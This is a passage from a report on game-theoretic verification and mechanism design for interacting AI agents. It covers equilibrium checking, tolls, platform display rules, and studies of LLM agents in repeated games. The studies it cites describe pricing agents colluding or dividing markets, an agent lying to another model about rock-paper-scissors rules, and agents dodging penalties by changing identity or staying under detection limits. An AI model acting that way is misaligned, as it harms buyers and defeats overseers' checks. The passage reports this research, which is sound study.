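2. Guess which agents achieve their goals. For each of the others, solve a parity game to find the states from which the rest of the agents, working together, could block that agent for good. Delete all other states, and any move that would let a blocked agent escape.
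3. Search what remains for an endless run in which all the supposed winners achieve their goals.
4. If there is no such run, try another guess.

To check whether a property holds in every equilibrium, EVE searches for an equilibrium that violates it. If it finds one, it returns the agents' strategies as a counterexample. Any run the search finds is an equilibrium. The agents follow it, and if a losing agent departs from it, the others switch to blocking that agent.

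If the guess for the original server is that neither agent achieves its goal, step 2 deletes nothing, because each agent can block the other forever by flooding. The search then finds the run in which both flood forever. On the server that drops floods, neither agent can block the other, so step 2 deletes everything unless the guess is that both agents succeed. In that case, the server keeps accepting jobs.

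The same method can show that a layout is unsafe before anyone builds it. Gutierrez and colleagues describe two robots on a small grid with obstacles, each of which must reach the opposite corner and must move at every step. In one layout, no equilibrium gets both robots to their corners without a crash, because one of them has no spare squares to move back and forth between while the other passes. In another layout, both robots have such squares, and a safe equilibrium exists.

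### How large a system can be

Gutierrez and colleagues timed EVE on two models of computers that keep copies of the same data. In the gossip model, each computer alternates between serving clients and exchanging updates. In the voting model, the computers vote on who may read or change the data. The table shows how long EVE took to check whether a property held in some equilibrium and whether it held in every equilibrium.

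| Agents | Gossip, some | Gossip, every | Voting, some | Voting, every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 s | 1.4 s | 1.7 s | 0.7 s |
| 5 | 36 s | 26 s | 2.7 s | 2.9 s |
| 6 | 634 s | 336 s | 14 s | 16 s |
| 7 | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours | 77 s | 102 s |
| 8 | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours | 486 s | 747 s |

The two other tools tested did worse, and neither could finish these gossip checks with five agents in two hours. The runs used an ordinary desktop computer, but faster hardware would not help much. Between four and six agents, each extra agent in the gossip model multiplied the time by 10 to 18. The number of guesses in step 2 also doubles with every agent, so a system of fifty agents, like the GPT drivers, would have more than a quadrillion guesses.

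Longer goals increase the running time even more than additional agents do. In the general case, the time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where *n* is the length of a goal. That is about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and 18 quintillion when *n* is 6. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows how far simpler goals reduce this time. In the table, "again and again" stands for statements of the form "if these things happen again and again, so do those".

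| Agents' goals | Property | Checking whether some equilibrium has the property |
|---|---|---|
| Any LTL statement | Any LTL statement | Doubly exponential time |
| Again and again | Any LTL statement | Polynomial memory |
| Again and again | Again and again | Polynomial time, if the number of agents is fixed |
| Highest average payoff | Any LTL statement | Polynomial memory |
| Highest average payoff | Again and again | NP-complete |

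A problem is *NP-complete* if a program can quickly check a proposed solution but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. The server example belongs in the third row, which is the easiest case. If agents cannot see everything that happens, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. This is a serious limit because competing companies' agents rarely see each other's costs or instructions.

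### Checking one agent against rational others

A company usually controls only its own agent. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, fix that agent's strategy and ask whether it achieves its objective against every rational response from the others. When agents are judged by their average payoff, a program can quickly confirm that a given rational response makes the agent fail, but finding such a response may take exponential time. When payoffs are discounted, as in the pricing experiments, the problem is at least as hard as one that was still open when they published. If agents must keep a stock of fuel or money from running out, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case.

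Checking that proposed strategies form an equilibrium is usually much easier than ruling out every bad equilibrium. Brice and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for this check in four of their five classes of game. An operator who wants to make a good equilibrium the default could therefore confirm quickly that no agent would gain by leaving it, even if the harder check took too long.

A system can also pass a check only because it has no equilibria. Suppose two agents each control a switch, and one wants the switches to match while the other wants them to differ. One of them can always gain by flipping its switch, so without randomisation there is no equilibrium. Any property, however absurd, then holds in every equilibrium, because there are none. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* discusses a related case, the "temptation of chaos", in which an agent always receives 0 but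 passes a test that requires more than 1, because the others have no rational response to it. The suggested remedy is to test the agent against the responses that come closest to being rational.

### Changing the rewards

If a check finds a bad equilibrium, the designer can look for a small change that removes it. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues call this *equilibrium design* (*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, 2019). The designer has a fixed budget of extra rewards to give particular agents in particular states. The weak version of the problem is to find a reward scheme under which some equilibrium has the desired property. The strong version requires that at least one equilibrium exists and that all of them have the property.

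Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, give an example with two robots that shuttle forever between opposite corners of a grid three squares wide and two deep. Each trip takes two moves, through either of two middle squares. Each move subtracts 1 from a robot's payoff and each arrival adds 3, so both routes earn an average of ½ per move. At some equilibria, the robots keep meeting in the same middle square. The solution gives one robot an extra 1 whenever it arrives through the lower middle square, and the other an extra 1 whenever it arrives through the upper one. Each robot then averages 1 per move on its own route, and in every equilibrium they eventually stop meeting. They may still meet a few times at the start, because a finite number of bad trips doesn't change a long-run average.

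The same idea works on the server that accepts floods. Suppose each agent earns a point whenever the server accepts its job, and tries to maximise its average points per round. Suppose also that Ana's agent gets one extra point in any round when it polls politely and Ben's agent floods. Ana's agent can then earn a point every round by always polling politely, whatever Ben's agent does, so both agents flooding for ever is no longer an equilibrium. This is the smallest change possible if rewards are whole points, and it guarantees that the server keeps accepting jobs.

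However, the change allows an equilibrium in which Ben's agent floods forever and Ana's agent collects its bonus while her jobs never run. To guarantee service to both clients, the designer could give each agent two extra points for polling politely while the other floods, and one extra point when both poll politely. Polite polling would then always earn two points, and flooding at most one. This adds six points to the rules instead of one, so the smallest sufficient change depends heavily on which property the designer wants.

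The budget counts each reward once, even if an agent collects it in every round, so it measures the size of the change to the rules and not what the scheme costs to run. There can be many schemes to consider. With two agents, ten states and a budget of ten units, there are about 30 million. The method also assumes that the designer knows the whole game, including every agent's payoffs. (Tolls and mediators, which also change a game's rules, can require less knowledge.)

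### When nobody has a model

A designer who can't write down a complete model may still be able to simulate the system. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) train agents by trial and error, with rewards that depend on whether an episode satisfied each agent's goal. One goal in their pursuit game is for an intruder to break through without any collision. After training, they run new simulations to estimate how often each goal is met, with a margin of error, and search for ways an agent could gain by changing its strategy.

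Because the search has a limited budget, it can miss a profitable change. The method also finds only one set of strategies at a time, so it can neither prove that no suitable equilibrium exists nor rule out a harmful one.

### Agents that don't play equilibria

Even a perfect check covers only equilibrium play, and language model agents often do something else. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. Each paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, this is Tullock's contest with a prize of 2. At equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and has a net gain of 0.5.

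Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round reached the equilibrium. When agents were instead given a prompt covering ten rounds, told that lower bids would help everyone and advised to punish rivals who bid high, they cut their bids and approached the best joint outcome. If both bid 0.1, for example, each gains 0.9, but an agent that raised its bid to 0.35 while the other stayed at 0.1 would gain about 1.2 in that round.

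In a second game, an agent that chose quantity *x* while its rival chose *y* earned *x*(15 − *x* − *y*). Both agents started at the equilibrium quantity of 5 and had cut this to 3.75 by round five, which maximises their joint payoff. If the agents are sellers, this is the output a cartel would choose. When the researchers made one agent return to a high quantity, the other raised its own to 5, more than its best response. Cooperation weakened as the last round approached. Agents with very different payoffs played best responses. In larger groups, agents that saw only the total of everyone's choices behaved erratically, although the total was all they needed.

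A check that assumed equilibrium play in each round would have correctly predicted the behaviour of the agents told to care only about the current round, but not that of the cooperative agents. Modelling the game as endless would help with the cooperative agents, because the threat of punishment can then sustain the joint optimum as an equilibrium, but it would not help with the erratic ones. Yao and colleagues also note that their results depend on the prompt and the model, so a company that changed either might need to repeat the check.

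*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives more reason to expect equilibrium play. It proves that, under certain assumptions, agents in endlessly repeated games eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if they learn from past play what others are likely to do and respond well to it. In its tests, agents played copies of themselves in five games, from the prisoner's dilemma to marketing promotions. But the proof doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, and in the server example it could be the one in which both flood. If the result holds widely, checking every equilibrium becomes more important.

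Few of these methods have been applied to language model agents so far. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), nobody had yet used formal verification to check whether such agents follow a negotiation protocol. The paper's system uses a lighter method, a program that checks each message against fixed rules while the agents run. This can catch an agent that breaks the protocol, but not two agents that flood a server whose rules allow flooding, because neither sends a forbidden message.

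## Can the rules of the interaction be changed so that self-interest does no harm?

An agent that holds back while others don't makes its own principal worse off, so asking agents for restraint works only if they all comply. Whoever runs a road, a marketplace or an agent platform can instead change the payoff of each choice so that selfish agents do no harm. Equilibrium design searches a complete model of the system for a small change in rewards that does this, but some older methods need far less information.

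### Charging for the delay

In Pigou's example, everybody takes the narrow road and spends an hour on it. Suppose the operator charges each driver there a toll worth the *x* hours by which that driver delays the others. With travel time and toll combined, the narrow road then costs each driver the equivalent of 2*x* hours. The wide road still takes 1 hour, so drivers switch until 2*x* = 1. Half of them end up on each road, the average trip takes 45 minutes and the price of anarchy is 1.

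A fixed toll works too. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) defines the *Pigouvian toll* on a road as the traffic it carries in the best arrangement, multiplied by how fast its delay rises with traffic. For the narrow road, the toll is 1/2 × 1, or the money equivalent of half an hour. With such tolls, selfish drivers produce the best arrangement in any network if each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, the total traffic is fixed, and the delay on each road depends only on that road's own traffic.

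The toll alone doesn't make drivers better off. Those on the wide road still spend an hour, and those on the narrow road spend half an hour plus a toll worth another half hour, so the operator collects the whole gain. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) cites a general result that, if tolls count as a cost, these tolls bring no improvement in networks where each road's delay is a straight-line function of its traffic. To make the drivers better off, the operator has to give the money back, for example by paying every driver an equal share, worth 15 minutes, whichever road they take.

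To set a fixed toll, the operator must know how the delay on each road depends on traffic and, in general, how much traffic there will be. To set a toll that follows current traffic, the operator needs only the delay curve and a traffic count, which the owner of a server can usually get from its logs. Either toll also requires putting a money value on an hour of users' time. According to *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017), the simple formula fails when some users value time more than others, although suitable tolls still exist if all the traffic has the same start and destination.

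A developer who controls the agents' rewards can apply the same idea without money by scoring each agent on its *marginal contribution*, the difference its choice makes to everyone's total. If Ana's agent floods the queue, her wait falls by one hour and Ben's rises by two, so the agent scores −1 whatever Ben's agent does. Holding back scores 0, so an agent that only maximizes its score holds back. A toll worth two hours for flooding would create the same incentive, because it would leave the agent one hour worse off overall.

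### When the users are few

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) shows that this reasoning can backfire with a limited number of agents. In the example of the three agents that can go the long way round the servers, each extra user of a server delays every other user by a second, so the toll is equivalent to one second of delay for each other user.

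At the bad equilibrium, an agent that goes the long way waits 5 seconds and pays tolls worth 2, for a total cost of 7. If it switched to its own servers, it would still wait 5 seconds but pay tolls worth 3, for a total cost of 8. The tolls give each agent a reason to stay at the bad equilibrium, whereas without them it would be indifferent between the two routes. Working directly is still an equilibrium, so the tolls keep the price of stability at 1 but don't improve the worst case.

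A flat fee for each use of a server, however small, would end the bad equilibrium, because the long way uses three servers and the direct way uses two. Paccagnan and colleagues calculated how much different tolls can lower the upper bound on the price of anarchy across all congestion games of a given type. Each toll in the table depends only on the server's own delay curve.

| Delay rises at most with | No toll | Marginal toll | Best flat toll | Best toll that follows traffic |
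|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| The square of traffic | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.10 |
| The cube of traffic | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.55 |

Existing tolls that use information about the whole system, including every user's options, do only slightly better, with ceilings of 2, 5 and 15 on the price of anarchy. These figures also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, so they apply to agents that are still learning, once their regret is low. The marginal toll's poor result comes from games constructed to be difficult. In a fixed network, the outcome under that toll approaches the optimum as the number of agents grows.

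### Rewarding sellers that cut prices

An operator would have to know the competitive price to put a toll on high prices. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies marketplace rules that do not require this knowledge. The platform controls which sellers each shopper sees and gives more exposure to those that cut their prices.

Under the simpler rule, shoppers see only the cheapest sellers, which lowers prices but reduces variety. In theory, competing sellers will drop their prices to cost, and shoppers are better off even if the platform hides 63% of the products. But a cartel of patient sellers survives this rule. It lowers its prices only a little, so shoppers lose more from the reduced variety than they gain from the lower prices.

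The dynamic rule makes it profitable to break the cartel. The cheapest seller wins the display and keeps it in later periods, as long as it never raises its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. In the earlier market with identical goods, a unit costs 0.10, buyers pay up to 0.36 and two colluding sellers earn 130 each per period. With a margin of 0.15, a seller that drops its price to 0.347 wins the display and earns 247 in that period. From the next period it can charge 0.25 and keep all the buyers, because a rival would have to sell below cost to displace it. It then earns 150 per period, more than it earned in the cartel, so the threat of a price war no longer deters it from undercutting, however patient the sellers are.

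The simulations used two Q-learning sellers in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues built. The table shows how each rule changed buyers' gain, using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020).

| Goods | Price with no rule (competitive price) | Simple rule | Dynamic rule, at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | 1.68 (1.47) | −7% | +25% |
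| Nearly identical | 1.74 (1.10) | +35% | +75% |

The dynamic rule worked best when it applied to 96–99% of shoppers and the rest saw both sellers. At 100% the benefit dropped sharply, probably because a hidden seller then earned nothing over a wide range of prices and couldn't learn which price cuts would help. The result also depends on how the programs learn. When each rule applied to 70% of shoppers and the goods were clearly different, the dynamic rule helped buyers in 68% of the 10,000 learning settings tested, and the simple rule in 13%. With three sellers, the figures were 98% and 0%.

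Buyers' gain rose by up to 50% instead of 25% when the programs could track which seller held the display, so a platform has a reason to tell sellers how its rule works. Mibuari and Parkes (2022) object that such rules protect buyers by limiting their choice to a single seller. They propose that the platform learn its display rules by trial and error instead.

### Letting agents make their own arrangements

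Language model agents can also make rules for themselves. Tewolde and colleagues gave their six models four ways to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in all. In the table, 0% is the result when everyone is selfish and 100% is the result when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulated population of users moved to the models that earned more.

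| Mechanism | What it adds | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | A new partner each round, with a record of its recent choices | 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | The same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | A mediator to which agents can hand their decision | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Payments between agents that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

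For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed an arrangement and the group voted on which to use. A good mediator for Ana's and Ben's agents would hold back for both if both delegate, and flood for the one that delegates if the other doesn't. If Ben's agent delegates, Ana waits one hour if her agent does too and at least two if it doesn't. If Ben's agent floods without delegating, delegating doesn't lengthen Ana's wait, because the mediator floods for her. A good contract would work like the toll, except that any agent that floods would pay the two hours' worth to the other client.

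Reputation did badly, and also showing agents the histories of their partners' past partners lowered the score to 23%. Many models acted selfishly with strangers at first, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

In the last column, competition between users favours cooperation. Willis and colleagues found the opposite in their simulated population, but those users had no mediators or contracts. Tewolde and colleagues' models were also given every payoff, and the mediator and contracts were free and perfectly reliable. Outside a test, somebody has to verify who flooded and collect the payment.

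In the theory behind the benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation can each make cooperation an equilibrium. But it remains an equilibrium for every agent to act selfishly, for example by rejecting the contract. In Ana and Ben's queue, the mechanisms therefore lower the price of stability from 2 to 1 but leave the price of anarchy at 2.

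### Published rules with penalties

*Institutional AI* tests rules that bind agents whether or not they agree to them. In its market, two firms can collude by dividing two goods between them, and a written ban on collusion made little difference. The researchers then added a public list of violations and penalties. A program that uses no language model checks each round's output for warning signs, such as one firm supplying most of a good. An offender first gets a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The last resort is suspension. Firms that return to competing earn credits against their fines.

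Each regime ran 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing copies of themselves and one another.

| Regime | Average market division (0 to 4) | Runs with severe division |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% |
| Published rules with penalties | 1.82 | 6% |

The penalties reduced market division with all six combinations of models. The ban made GPT-5 Mini worse, raising its score from 2.93 to 3.60. In theory, a penalty deters a firm that cares only about profit if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns a firm an extra $30 a round and the program detects it half the time, the penalty must be at least $60.

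The threat of penalties alone wasn't enough, because 81 of the 90 runs led to at least one penalty, and the program issued 427 fines. The results also don't show how much buyers gained. The firms' total profit fell by 16%, but the fines may account for some of that. The score for market division uses the same two measures that trigger the penalties, concentration and specialisation, so firms that learned to stay just under the limits would appear to have stopped dividing the market. The researchers list this among the weaknesses of their design.

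### Training agents to reciprocate

Agents can also enforce cooperation themselves by cooperating with those that cooperate and punishing those that don't. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned the agent a high reward, doesn't teach this. In three two-player games, models from several families all became greedy when trained this way.

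They then trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, with Advantage Alignment. This method adds a term to the training update that depends on how the agent has fared in recent rounds. If the agent has done well, the training also strengthens choices that help the other agent, and if it has done badly, the training discourages them.

In one of the games, two agents divide coins over several rounds. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 to the other. A rock-paper-scissors draw decides which agent gets the higher value, and each agent sees only its own hand. The agents exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Together they score highest if they are honest and the agent that values the coins more takes them all. The table shows average points per round.

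| Training | Against its own kind | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Rewarded for the pair's total | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents rewarded for the group's total gain did best among themselves but had no defense against a greedy agent. Any agent that puts the group first regardless of how others behave runs this risk. The reciprocating agents achieved a smaller joint gain but lost little to the greedy agent, and a new agent trained to exploit a reciprocating one learned to cooperate. An agent trained against a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to tell it that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this false claim.

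Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, failed. Piche and colleagues tested their language models only in two-player games. In a large group, an agent that stops cooperating to punish one free rider also hurts everyone else.

### Mediating the choice of agent

Principals make their most important decisions before their agents interact, when they choose a model, a prompt and tools. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) treats that choice as a game of its own and argues that platforms should mediate it.

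In one of their examples, two companies send agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and company 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool shifts bargaining power towards company 2. These are the payoffs in three of the eight possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Company 1 | Company 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
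| Strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Company 1 does better with the cheap model whatever company 2 does, and company 2 does better with the cheap model and the tool whatever company 1 does. The top row is therefore the only equilibrium, although both companies would prefer the second. If the platform bans the tool, the companies end up in the third row, which has the highest total. Company 2 loses 0.05 from the ban and company 1 gains 0.72, so a small payment from company 1 could leave both better off than without the ban.

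Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data on 13 real models bargaining with each other. At the only equilibrium, one side used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Total welfare rose by about 11% when the platform allowed only Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash. If it allowed that model too, there was a second equilibrium worse than the original one. Welfare rose by about 30% when the platform recommended a pair of models to the two sides and gave vouchers to those who followed the recommendation. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original welfare.

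A platform can sometimes influence what companies choose by promising payments it never has to make. Suppose two companies must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages, and both lose if the formats differ. The platform can promise a large bonus to either company if it uses free-form language while the other uses the structured format. Free-form language is then the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both use it and the platform pays nothing.

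Private advice can be enough when the agents only need to spread out. A navigation service could tell 25 of the 50 GPT drivers to take one road and the rest to take the other. A driver who ignored the advice would lengthen their own trip by about a minute and a half, so each would have a reason to follow it.

### Who would run it

The operator of a mechanism has interests too. If separate companies owned Pigou's two roads and each maximised its own revenue, the narrow road would charge a toll worth 40 minutes of a driver's time and the wide road one worth 20. The average trip would take about 47 minutes, close to the best possible 45, but each driver's time and toll together would be worth 80 minutes, compared with 60 on free roads. *Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks* (2018) describes how to cap tolls so that every owner charges the maximum and traffic is optimal. The Pigouvian tolls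 are one such set of caps. If the wide road's toll is capped at zero, the owner of the narrow road earns most by charging exactly 30 minutes' worth, which is the Pigouvian toll.

Marketplaces face a similar conflict because many take a share of sellers' revenue. In simulations by Johnson and colleagues, the rules that helped buyers reduced revenue per shopper. When goods are clearly different, the dynamic rule would make up for the lost revenue only if each 1% gain to buyers attracted about 2% more shoppers. When goods are nearly identical, 0.3% more shoppers would be enough.

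Agents will also look for ways around the rules. Colluding sellers can respond to the simple display rule by charging the same high price and taking turns being displayed, so Johnson and colleagues conclude that a rule may need to depend on past prices and treat sellers unequally. *Institutional AI* lists as an open problem that agents can easily change identity, since a suspended agent could come back under another name.

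Many agents share no platform. Madmon and Tennenholtz concede that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that could impose payments, and *Institutional AI* notes that agents from different organisations have no common authority they all trust, while privacy law limits how far their operators can pool logs. The lack of a shared authority matters less for congestion, because the owner of an overloaded server can charge for its use without anyone's cooperation. A small code-hosting site, for example, could charge crawlers per request. It matters more when two shops set prices on their own websites, because neither depends on a third party that could impose a rule.

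The tools that help agents cooperate also help them collude, as Tewolde and colleagues warn. If both sellers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma keep prices high, each earns 2, and one that undercuts alone earns 3. A contract under which any seller that undercuts pays the other 2 makes high prices the best choice for both, whatever the other does. A mediator could coordinate prices among competing sellers, as the Justice Department accused RealPage of helping landlords do. Two pricing agents trained to reciprocate could keep prices high without a contract or a mediator. Buyers don't sign these contracts, so the terms don't account for their interests. A marketplace could require agents to disclose contracts that mention price, but this would miss sellers that had learned to punish undercutting without a contract.
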